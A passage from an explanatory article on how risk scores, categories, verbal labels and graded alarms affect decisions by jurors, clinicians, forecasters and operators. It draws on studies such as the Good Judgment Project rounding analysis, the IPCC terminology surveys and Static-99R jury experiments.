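No cases score between 0.15 and 0.35, so users whose cut-off lies in that gap would make the same decisions with the flag or the score, even if the flag's cut-off differs from theirs. These users consider a miss about 1.9 to 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If an agency has one action, one cut-off and staff who accept it, the score adds nothing to that decision.

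The numeric score can add information when staff know facts about a case that the tool doesn't. Suppose the user with a cut-off of 0.2 can also find out whether a defendant has a steady job. In this invented example, 60% of people without the outcome and 20% of people with it have a steady job, whatever their score. Learning that the defendant has one then divides the odds of the outcome by three, and learning that they don't doubles the odds.

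With the scores, knowing whether a defendant has a job changes the user's decisions. The risk for people scored at 0.35 who have a job falls to 15%, below the cut-off, and the risk for people scored at 0.15 who don't have one rises to 26%, above it. The total cost drops from 420 to 356. With the flag alone, a flagged person with a job is still above the cut-off at 23%, and an unflagged person without one is still below it at 17%, so the user makes the same decisions as before and the total cost stays at 420. The flag makes the user's knowledge about the defendant useless, even though it had seemed to do this user no harm.

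In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as a second for every user, whatever they stand to gain or lose and whatever their prior beliefs, exactly when someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything more about the outcome. Anyone who knows the cut-offs can work out the category from the score, but not the score from the category. A user who makes the best use of the score therefore never does worse than with the category, and some users do better.

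Under Blackwell's theorem, a category can still be more useful than a number to some users if it comes from a more accurate model or uses additional information. In that case, neither can be worked out from the other, and different users may be right to prefer different ones. The supervision recommendations in New York, for example, used a separate violence scale as well as the score for reoffending. The theorem also assumes that reading the number takes no effort and that people use it correctly, and these assumptions need to be tested in experiments.

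### Risk matrices

Cutting a single scale into categories can make unequal risks look equal, but it can't put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one. That can happen when two scales are cut and the results are combined, as in a risk matrix. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high" in each cell. Engineers, project managers and security agencies use these grids to decide what to deal with first. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (not the D. R. Cox of the grouping result) examined them, measuring the true size of a risk as likelihood times severity.

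A two-by-two matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In this example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5, and risk is their product. A hazard is "high" if it is above the cut on both scales, "medium" if it is above on one, and "low" otherwise. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 has a risk of about 0.20 and is rated "low". A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1 has a risk of 0.06 and is rated "medium". An agency that works down the ratings would deal with the second hazard first, although its risk is less than a third as large.

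A finer grid makes the largest of these errors smaller but doesn't remove them. When a cut on the likelihood scale separates two neighbouring cells with different ratings, one hazard can lie just below the cut with the highest severity in its cell, and another just above it with the lowest. Their likelihoods are almost identical, so the more severe hazard is the larger risk, yet it has the lower rating. The same argument works for a cut on the severity scale. A matrix can therefore avoid misordering hazards only if it gives every cell the same rating.

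The errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common with accidents. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. In the two-by-two matrix, every hazard rated "low" has a risk of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated "medium" has a risk below that. The ratings are in exactly the wrong order, so choosing at random would be better. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such conditions. The matrix makes fewer mistakes when likelihood and severity rise together.

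The same argument applies to any overall measure of risk that rises smoothly with both scales, not only to one that multiplies them. It therefore covers grids that combine bands of risk for two different outcomes, such as missed court dates and new arrests. A defendant just below the cutoff for a higher band on both scales can pose a greater overall risk than one just above the cutoff on one scale and very low on the other.

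### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The largest test of how much information coarse categories lose in practice comes from foreign policy, where American intelligence agencies have long preferred words to numbers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who gave numeric probabilities for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

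Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bins, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They chose the numbers of bins to match common ways of writing intelligence reports: two for phrases like "we judge", three for levels of confidence, and seven for the official scale from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much worse the Brier score became, with the mean across questions followed by the median.

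| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% / 1.2% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 31.4% / 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% / 0.2% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 15.0% / 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% / 2.4% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 48.6% / 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 40.4% / 10.2% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 562.0% / 141.7% |

The large percentage losses for the superforecasters come partly from dividing by very small scores. If someone correctly gives an event a 1% chance, the expected Brier score is about 0.010. Rounding to two bins changes the forecast to 25% and raises the expected score to 0.068, nearly seven times as high. With seven equal bins, the forecast becomes 7% and the expected score rises by 38%. Superforecasters lost accuracy in all seven bins, but their mean loss was 86% in the outermost bins and 2% in the middle one.

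Superforecasters lost much less information when the cuts were placed differently. Their mean loss was 6.1% instead of 40.4% with the seven-step scale that the Director of National Intelligence recommended, which has narrow bins at the ends ("remote" covers only 1% to 5%). A tool that predicts something rare, such as a violent arrest within a month, has most of its cases near zero, so if its designers want to use categories, they need several cuts at the low end of the scale.

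The rounding was simulated. All the forecasters gave numbers, and nobody had to write or read "likely", so the study measures what is lost when a known probability is replaced by the midpoint of its bin. The findings held when Friedman and colleagues used the average forecast in each bin instead. But the forecasters were human volunteers, and their questions closed 76 days later on average. A statistical tool may be better or worse than they were at telling 30% from 40%, so the study's percentages don't carry over to it.

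### Are fine distinctions worth keeping in a noisy score?

Friedman and colleagues quote a passage in an intelligence textbook questioning whether a 6-in-10 chance really differs from a 7-in-10 chance. The objection also applies to software. If a model can't reliably distinguish 60% from 70%, merging the two should lose little information, and may even keep the reader from relying on a false distinction.

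The decomposition by Stephenson and colleagues makes it possible to say exactly when this is true. Let b be the real difference in outcome rates that goes with each point of difference in the stated probabilities inside a bin. Replacing each forecast with its bin's average then changes the Brier score by

(2b − 1) × the variance of the forecasts inside the bins.

For calibrated probabilities, b is 1 and binning worsens the score by the full variance. If b is one half, binning doesn't change the score. For example, a tool might give two equally large groups 30% and 50% when the true rates are 35% and 45%. Each forecast is off by five points, and would still be if the tool reported 40% for both. If the tool exaggerates differences more than that, binning improves the score.

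Rounding the tournament's most extreme forecasts to seven bins improved the median Brier score across all forecasters by 0.5%. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident errors more heavily, it improved the median by 7.5%. Many forecasters had evidently been overconfident, and rounding to the midpoint of a bin made their forecasts more cautious.

The untrained forecasters who worked alone are the best test of the objection, because they had the worst scores. Seven bins made their scores worse by half a per cent or less, as the objection predicts. But three bins made them 5.9% worse on average and two bins 15% worse, so even the weakest group knew more than "high", "medium" and "low" could express. They still lost much less than the superforecasters. Friedman and colleagues also estimated the smallest number of bins each person could use without a detectable loss. The average was 11.3 for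 superforecasters, and the researchers' simplest model implies about 3.6 for an ordinary forecaster of average skill. People who answered few questions would tend to get a low estimate whatever their ability, because small losses are harder to detect with little data.

Cohen argues that even a crude measurement should not be split into two groups, because the split adds a new error to the one already there. His result doesn't contradict the tournament's, because he measures correlation, which doesn't change when all the differences are exaggerated by the same factor. A split at the average keeps 64% of the variance that a normally distributed predictor explains, so a predictor that explained 16% would then explain about 10%, and one that explained 4% would explain about 2.6%.

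Recalibration corrects exaggerated differences better than binning does. In the example above, the developer could report 35% and 45% instead of 30% and 50%. These probabilities would match the outcomes and still show which group is riskier. Reporting 40% for both groups would remove that distinction.

Recalibration needs outcome data, though, and a small agency may have little. With 300 past cases spread evenly over ten deciles, a rate of 35% in one decile has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. If the agency sorts the same cases into three equal categories, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. Stephenson and colleagues list this smoothing as an advantage of binning. But an agency can keep the distinctions between deciles and still smooth the rates by fitting a curve through all ten, as Lansing did in New York.

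## How do people misread numbers, and how do they misread labels?

Blackwell's theorem implies that a score is at least as useful as any category made from it, provided that the reader understands the score. Experiments have found that many readers misunderstand scores, and that many also misunderstand the words used instead.

### Base rates, ranks and ratios

A reader who neglects the base rate confuses a tool's accuracy with the chance that its warning is right. If 2% of cases have an outcome, and a tool catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 10% of the others, a flagged case has only about a 16% chance of having the outcome. Such a reader may take the flag to mean a 90% chance. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how to tell patients about their risk of breaking a bone, reports that physicians also often went wrong when they used conditional probabilities to work out positive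 predictive values, the chance that a positive result is right. They did dramatically better when they got the same information as natural frequencies, which are counts of people.

Natural frequencies are counts that start from the whole group. For example, of 1,000 cases, the tool flags 18 of the 20 with the outcome and 98 of the 980 without it, or 116 in all. The percentages are harder to combine because the 90% is a share of cases with the outcome, the 10% is a share of cases without it, and the 2% is a share of all cases. A reader has to multiply the first two by the sizes of their groups before comparing them. Natural frequencies already include that multiplication, so the reader only has to divide 18 by 116 to find the share of flagged cases that have the outcome.

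Some readers have the wrong base rate in mind. According to research quoted by Palo Alto University, 75% to 80% of laypeople believe that sexual offenders will reoffend, while studies put the actual rate at about 11.5%. Stating the real rate doesn't always help. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several ways of describing a hypothetical defendant's risk to 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports that neither examples of base rates nor visual aids helped them.

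Readers can also mistake a rank for a probability. A man who scores at the 94th percentile on Static-99R, the checklist for sexual offenders, has a 17.6% risk of reoffending. Anyone who reads his percentile as a 94% chance overstates that risk more than fivefold. Public Safety Canada's examples of numbers that an evaluator might report include a 46% chance of violent reoffending within five years and a place in the top 19% of offenders. A hurried reader could take the 19% for a fairly low probability, but it means the offender ranks above about four-fifths of offenders.

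A relative risk is hard to interpret without the baseline risk. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, visitors to the BBC's news website saw one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. In one, they read that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chance of impairment by 50%. The other gave the rates, which were roughly nine in 100 among people who ate that much and 19 in 100 among those who ate less than one portion. The version with the rates did better. A 50% fall could also have meant a drop from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

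People can misread even simple counts. According to Public Safety Canada, most people consider a risk of 1,286 in 10,000 worse than one of 24.14 in 100, although the first risk is about half as large. They notice the numerator and pay too little attention to the denominator, an error psychologists call denominator neglect. An agency can avoid it by using the same denominator for every risk.

### "20 out of 100" and "20%"

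People can react differently to the same probability depending on whether it is written as a count or a percentage. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied this with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of real psychiatric cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital.

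Clinicians judged patients to be much more dangerous when they read the risk as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 patients", than as a probability, such as "20% likely". They were also more likely to keep the patient in hospital. Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind. Someone who reads "20 out of 100" may picture twenty violent people, rather than one person who will probably harm nobody.

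The clinicians' own estimates depended on the answer scale. They gave lower probabilities when it offered more choices among small values, and neither instruction in making such judgments nor a switch to frequencies removed this effect. Clinicians gave lower estimates on average when they answered in frequencies, but those who gave a particular estimate as a frequency considered the patient riskier than those who gave the same estimate as a probability. If an agency asks staff for their own estimates before showing them the tool's, the design of the form will probably influence their answers.

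A follow-up survey, *Communicating Violence Risk*, tested whether frequencies alarm people because they are easier to picture. If so, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Among 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work, both frequencies and vivid descriptions led to more cautious decisions, but only among those who worked in forensic facilities. This supports the explanation, but the effect may not extend to other professionals.

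Frequencies help readers reach the known correct answer in the base-rate problem. They also change how alarming a single person's risk seems, and there is no correct level of alarm. Under the expected-cost rule, 20% and 20 out of 100 should lead to the same decision. If they don't, at least some clinicians are not applying a consistent cut-off, but the experiments can't show which format brings them closer to the cut-off they would choose on reflection.

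### Numeracy and graphs

People who are comfortable with numbers may be less affected by whether a risk is written as a percentage or a count. In an experiment described by Decision Research, some readers learned that of every 100 patients similar to a Mr Jones, 10% would commit violence after discharge, and others that 10 would. The researchers expected highly numerate readers to think of both versions whichever one they read, and less numerate readers to rely on the one they were given.

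Graphs might help such readers. In *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication*, Hilton, Frank and colleagues (2017) first tested four kinds of graph on 442 students, who recommended security levels for two offenders one risk category apart. They counted a decision as good if it placed the riskier man under greater security. The less numerate students distinguished most clearly between the two men when they saw a bar graph of the probability.

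The researchers then tested the bar graph on 54 forensic clinicians and found no overall effect. The more experienced clinicians did distinguish between the offenders in the right direction when they had the graph, whereas their decisions without it were unrelated to the statistical risk. This result comes from a subgroup of a small sample, so it is a better reason to run another trial than to put a graph in every report.

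Clinicians can use a number even without a graph. In Hilton, Harris and colleagues' *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers* (2005), 60 experienced forensic clinicians read about one patient at relatively high risk of violence and one at relatively low risk, and decided where to place each. They distinguished best between the two when the file stated the probability. Without a probability or similar information, they tended to be cautious, and some declined to decide.

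### What do risk words mean?

A label requires no arithmetic, but people disagree about what it means. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) gave questionnaires to 60 forensic clinicians, who differed in how they interpreted the usual risk terms. Their verbal ratings of one group of violent offenders also changed when they compared it with another group. "High risk" may therefore mean high for this hospital, or high compared with the last case. Adding words to a numeric probability had no effect on the clinicians' hypothetical decisions.

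The most thorough research on such words concerns climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns a range of probabilities to each such term in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people what probabilities the writers had intended in 13 sentences. For each sentence, participants gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest values they thought the writers could have meant. Some could look up the official definitions at any time, and others never saw them. The table shows how many gave a range entirely within the official one.

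| Term | Official meaning | Without the definitions | With the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This test is strict, because someone who reads "very likely" as 85% to 99% fails it. About two-thirds of participants gave ranges for that term that partly overlapped the official one. Strictness is a weaker explanation for the "very unlikely" result, because about half of the participants gave a range entirely above 10%, whether or not they could consult the definitions.

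A later study collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Budescu reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) that people in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the numeric range beside the word doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even then, only about 40% of people gave figures that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu says this is because some participants couldn't entirely set aside their own opinions about the climate.

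Another remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu and other researchers used Americans' everyday understanding of the four terms to choose new cut-offs, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40% of the answers agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends adopting definitions closer to ordinary usage and always printing the range next to the word.

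Drug leaflets have caused larger errors. In a study of 120 patients taking statins, those told that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance at 34.2% on average, while those given the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the average estimates were 18.0% with the word and 2.1% with the number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reviews these experiments and notes that the wording also affected what people intended to do.

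Readers tend to interpret risk labels as closer to 50% than intended. When a tool predicts something uncommon, this matters most for the "low risk" label, because most people receive it. If that label means a 1% chance, readers who move it towards 50% will overestimate the danger from most of the people the tool assesses.

### The "fair chance"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, to assess the plan to land Cuban exiles and topple Fidel Castro. Their report gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), people understood this phrase differently. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant it as a warning, much as a grade of C means "fair" work. He later put the odds the chiefs had in mind at about three in ten.

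Defence Secretary Robert McNamara recalled understanding the warning. But the head of the Marine Corps thought that the plan should have worked, supporters of the invasion cited the phrase in briefings, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it. The rest of the sentence may have encouraged him. It added that even a partial success could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow, according to a chronology in the A-Mark Foundation's archive. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when people at a recent forecasting workshop translated "fair chance" into a number, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The median was 60%, twice Gray's figure.

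The participants had reasons to remember the episode in their own favour, and Gray gave his figure to a historian fifteen years later. A number might not have stopped the invasion, since McNamara knew the chiefs considered success unlikely and still thought the plan was the best opportunity available. But "30%" would have made it much harder for Kennedy to mistake a warning for an endorsement.

Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, had begun trying to assign fixed numbers to such phrases in the early 1950s, before the invasion. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) begins with an officer describing an airfield in an aerial photograph. The officer can give its exact location and runway length, but calls it "almost certainly" military. Kent's proposal to give these phrases fixed numeric meanings did not prevail.

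Numbers can cause confusion too. In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. One CIA officer said 95%, another said about 60%, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical side gave figures as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". But the advisers already disagreed before anyone used numbers, and a word such as "probably" would have hidden how much. Obama could also have used the numbers to check whether the disagreement mattered. If he was willing to order the raid at a 25% chance, for example, all of the estimates supported it.

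### Labels and numbers in front of jurors

The experiments so far test numbers or words, but seldom compare them directly. Varela and colleagues (2014) compared them in an experiment with 211 people called for jury duty, which Palo Alto University summarises. Everyone read a tutorial on Static-99R and a description of a sexual offender and his crimes. His score was either 1 or 6, and each participant read about it in one of three formats.

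| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Low" risk | "High" risk |
| Ratio | Three-quarters of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical rate |
| Rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 31.2% rearrested |

Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely the man was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and how strongly they supported the strictest supervision. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* explains that the researchers combined the three answers, which were closely related, into a single rating.

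Only the people who read labels rated the high scorer as significantly riskier than the low scorer. People who read ratios rated the two slightly differently, and people who read rates rated them almost the same, although 31.2% is more than three times 9.4%. Most of the labels' effect came from "high", which led to higher ratings than "2.91 times" or "31.2%". "Low" led to the lowest ratings for a score of 1, but the difference was not significant.

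Firm beliefs about sexual offenders may explain part of this. Across all formats, 95% of participants said the man would commit a new sex crime within five years. Among those who had just read that his reoffending rate was three-quarters of the typical one, almost 80% said he was more likely to reoffend than other offenders. Varela and colleagues suggest that these readers either didn't understand the ratio or thought all sexual offenders were dangerous regardless of the numbers. People who read about a low score also tended to rate the test results as unimportant and hard to understand.

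Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, asked mock jurors in a simulated hearing to decide whether to confine a man as a "sexually violent predator". Each juror heard a Static-99R result at one of four risk levels, given either as a label or as a numeric probability. Higher risk levels led to more decisions to confine the man among jurors who heard labels, but not among those who heard probabilities.

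Jurors overestimated the risk in both formats, especially when it was labeled "high". They also didn't distinguish well between the four levels. They seem to have sorted them into "low" and "high", so the two extra categories added little to their decisions.

In the experiment with 155 former jurors, those who heard only that the defendant was "medium risk", with no number attached, also severely overestimated his chance of reoffending, but the format made no difference to the jurors' decisions. The advantage that Varela and colleagues found for labels may also be fragile. Other researchers adapted their experiment, using newer Static-99R norms and 166 people from the general population. Participants rated the high scorer as riskier than the low scorer, but neither the format nor its combination with the score had any effect.

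In two experiments, labels seem to have improved the jurors' ranking of offenders but worsened their calibration. Ranking may matter more to a court that wants to confine the most dangerous people first, but a juror deciding whether one man's risk justifies confinement needs to know how large that risk is.

Misreading may not be the only explanation for the verdicts in the number format. More than half of the Texas jurors surveyed by Knighton and colleagues considered a 1% chance of a new sex crime enough to call a man "likely" to reoffend. A juror with a cut-off that low would find confinement justified at both 9.4% and 31.2%, so the verdict would stay the same. A "low" label could still change it by suggesting that an expert considers the risk acceptable, which would make the label closer to a recommendation than to evidence. But low cut-offs can't explain why Varela's participants also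 rated the two men as almost equally dangerous, so some of them probably did misunderstand or disregard the numbers.

### The case against categories

In *The case against categorical risk estimates* (2018), the psychologist Nicholas Scurich argues that experts should stop telling courts that someone is "high risk". He objects that people disagree about how much risk that means, and that sorting a continuous estimate into categories doesn't improve prediction.

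Scurich's main objection in *The case against categorical risk estimates* is that calling a risk "high" involves judging how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, and that this value judgment belongs to the jury. Psychologists once testified simply that a person was or wasn't "dangerous", a practice their profession later denounced. Scurich sees no difference in principle between those predictions and today's categories.

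*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) makes the related argument that medical AI should not report only its most likely label. For example, if a model gives a mole a 70% chance of being harmless and a 30% chance of being cancer, the most likely label is "harmless". But a doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk needs to know about the 30%.

Scurich acknowledges that judges and practitioners prefer categories, and that the most widely used forensic instruments require them. His opponents can add that some readers get little from numbers. *Implementation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction scores in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review, describes a poor district in South Africa where people thought of risk as something you either have or don't. Numeric probabilities were largely useless there, and participants preferred colour-coded categories with someone to explain them. *Beyond Fracture Probability*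 reports that patients with a fracture risk of 20% or more often regard it as low or intermediate. Doctors consider that risk high, so labelling it that way could correct the patients' mistake.

The objection that labels are vague also has a practical answer, which is to define them consistently. *Communicating the Results of Criterion Referenced Prediction Measures* (Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues, 2017) sets out principles for defining risk categories and describes new categories for Static-99R built on them. If every evaluator means the same thing by a label, readers can at least learn what it stands for. The climate research suggests they will learn more slowly than the researchers hope, especially if they have to look up the definition.

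Preference alone is weak evidence that a format works. Research finds that clinicians prefer to communicate in words, but the forensic clinicians in the 2005 experiment made their best decisions with a probability. The jury experiments are better evidence for labels, because the labels changed what people thought and decided. But they also strengthen Scurich's main objection, because if jurors ignore the number and follow the label, whoever defined "high" has partly decided the verdict. Scurich argues that the shortcomings of other formats don't justify this influence. Public Safety Canada found that the most accurate reports express the risk in several ways. Adding the number to the label lets a careful reader recover the estimate, but it doesn't ensure that a juror will use it.

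### How professionals read AI predictions

Researchers have begun to repeat these comparisons using AI predictions, with doctors and nurses as participants. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American cancer doctors three invented cases of advanced lung cancer. The doctors estimated how long each patient would live, saw a prediction from a hypothetical AI, and estimated again. The prediction was a range, such as 18 to 24 months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis", or both.

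Before the doctors saw the AI's prediction, 54.9% of their estimates were accurate, meaning within a third of the figure from an established prognostic index.

| AI's prediction | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Range of months | +27.4 | 16.8 to 38.1 |
| Comparison with other patients | +2.0 | −11.1 to 15.0 |
| Both | +33.4 | 23.9 to 42.8 |

The study's design strongly favoured predictions in months over the label "a poor prognosis". The researchers centred each range of months on the index's figure, so a doctor who copied any number in the range counted as accurate. Doctors who were told "a poor prognosis" had no number to copy. The results show that doctors accept a numeric prediction from an AI, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. The better estimates had almost no effect on the care doctors recommended. The share who recommended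 palliative care rose by 0.7 percentage points, and the share who recommended discussing the patient's wishes for future care rose by 1.3.

Ranges can show how uncertain a prediction is, but readers can misunderstand them too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need over the next 30 days. It surrounds each forecast with a 95% prediction interval, a band that should contain the actual number 95 times in 100. A wide band means that the forecast for that day is uncertain, not that the day will be busy.

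The nurses and shift planners who tried the prototype often misread the uncertainty bands around its demand forecasts. Some mistook a band's width for a peak or trough in demand, and brief explanations did not solve the problem. The bands also made users less confident in their decisions, which is reasonable when a forecast is uncertain but not when the user has misunderstood the display. The researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study does not test how well the software estimates uncertainty.

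*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses who were shown a plain prediction and two kinds of interval. The nurses had mixed opinions of the plain prediction and disliked the simpler intervals, which they found unclear. They responded better to narrower, calibrated intervals. But the survey was about usefulness, and the planners' errors suggest that people can find a display clear while misreading it.

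Clinicians may want different outputs from an AI depending on why it is uncertain. A 60% probability can mean that the patient's condition is ambiguous or that the model has seen few similar patients, and clinicians can't tell which from the number alone. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI systems that prescribe drugs, gave clinicians a scenario of each kind. When the condition was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the AI to give no recommendation. When the AI lacked knowledge, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted no recommendation.

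The format may also affect how much people rely on the AI. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others on skin cancer screening. Users who saw the AI's uncertainty expressed as a frequency adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less inclined to favour whatever confirmed their first opinion.

A planned UCSF trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, will compare several ways of displaying probability. The registry lists it as not yet recruiting. About 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will receive eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five possible diagnoses, then see the AI's output and estimate again. The output will be either an ordinary predicted probability or one that takes the clinician's first estimate into account, each with or without a 95% confidence interval.

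The second kind of probability would be calculated by combining the evidence with the doctor's starting estimate, a step people skip when they neglect the base rate. Evidence that multiplies the odds by nine would appear as 69% to a doctor who started at 20% and as 16% to one who started at 2%, so a doctor who starts much too low will also end too low.

The AI's prediction will be deliberately misleading in half of each participant's cases, so the trial can test whether a different display helps clinicians recover when the number is wrong. Parikh and colleagues' experiment could not test this.

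## Do graded warnings lead to better decisions than yes-or-no alarms?

Pilots and plant operators may get dozens of warnings in a shift while busy with other work, so their response to each one depends partly on how often earlier ones were right. A *binary alarm* is either on or off, while a *likelihood alarm* has three or more states, such as green for normal, yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) and tested one with four levels. According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), it helped people respond to the alarms when their other task was difficult but did not improve their work on that task.

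### The system's evidence and the operator's

Signal detection theory treats an alarm system as a noisy measurement with a cut-off. Suppose that a sensor checks containers of a chemical. Faulty containers give higher readings on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The sensor's d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it can be calculated from the results:

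d′ = z(share of faulty containers flagged) − z(share of sound containers flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The table shows three possible cut-offs for a sensor with a d′ of about 1.7, used on 100 containers of which 30 are faulty. The figures follow from the settings that Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used in an experiment.

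| Cut-off | Faulty containers flagged | Sound containers flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 of 30 | 39 of 70 | 43% |
| Middle | 23 of 30 | 11 of 70 | 68% |
| High | 14 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 88% |

The operator may have evidence too. A pilot can look at the traffic display, and a baggage screener can look at the X-ray image. This evidence has a d′ of its own, and so do the final decisions that the operator and the system reach together. If the two make their errors independently and the operator combines their evidence perfectly, the joint result is

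joint d′ = √(operator's d′² + system's d′²).

An operator with a d′ of 2 and a system with a d′ of 3 could therefore reach a d′ of 3.6 together, but only if the operator knows how strong the system's evidence is on each occasion. With only a yes or no, their maximum is somewhat lower.

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means not acting when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that the alarm is often false, while misses mainly reduce reliance, because people learn to keep watching when it is silent.

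### Why people ignore alarms

Designers usually set an alarm's cut-off low because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. As a result, most alarms are false when faults are rare.

People who keep getting false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, describe two common patterns. Some people answer nearly all alarms or nearly none, while others answer roughly the share they expect to be real (*probability matching*). In one earlier experiment, the share of participants who answered almost every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the proportion of alarms that were real (the positive predictive value) rose from 50% to 90%. Many participants ignored nearly all alarms when fewer than 40% were real.

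Probability matching leads to unnecessary errors when people can't tell which alarms are real. If 70 of 100 alarms are real, someone who answers all of them makes 30 errors. Someone who matches that rate by answering 70 at random answers 21 false alarms and ignores 21 real ones, which makes 42 errors.

However, ignoring every alarm can be sensible. At the low cut-off in the table, only 43% of alarms are real, so an operator who has no other evidence and considers missing a real problem as bad as answering a false alarm does best to ignore them all. A likelihood alarm could help by showing which alarms are worth answering.

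### Two, three and four stages

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this with 44 students running a simulated chemical plant. In one task, students ordered chemicals by subtracting one three-digit number from another, and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. In the other, a sensor checked about six containers a minute, and students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a flagged one. They lost two points for each needless repair or unrepaired fault. They couldn't inspect the containers, so the alarm was their only evidence.

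Each student used one of three alarms. All three had a d′ of 1.7 and flagged 68 out of 100 containers. The binary alarm showed all 68 in red. The three-stage alarm used the high cut-off to separate red alarms from yellow warnings, and the four-stage alarm also used the middle cut-off to separate amber warnings from yellow ones. Students first practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them how often each signal was right.

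| Alarm | Signal | Faulty containers | Signals answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 29 of 68 | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 15 of 52 | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 9 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 6 of 34 | 1 of 34 |

Students with the three-stage alarm made significantly fewer wrong decisions than those with the binary alarm, and students with the four-stage alarm made the fewest. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, which are usually the more dangerous error, or in performance on the ordering task.

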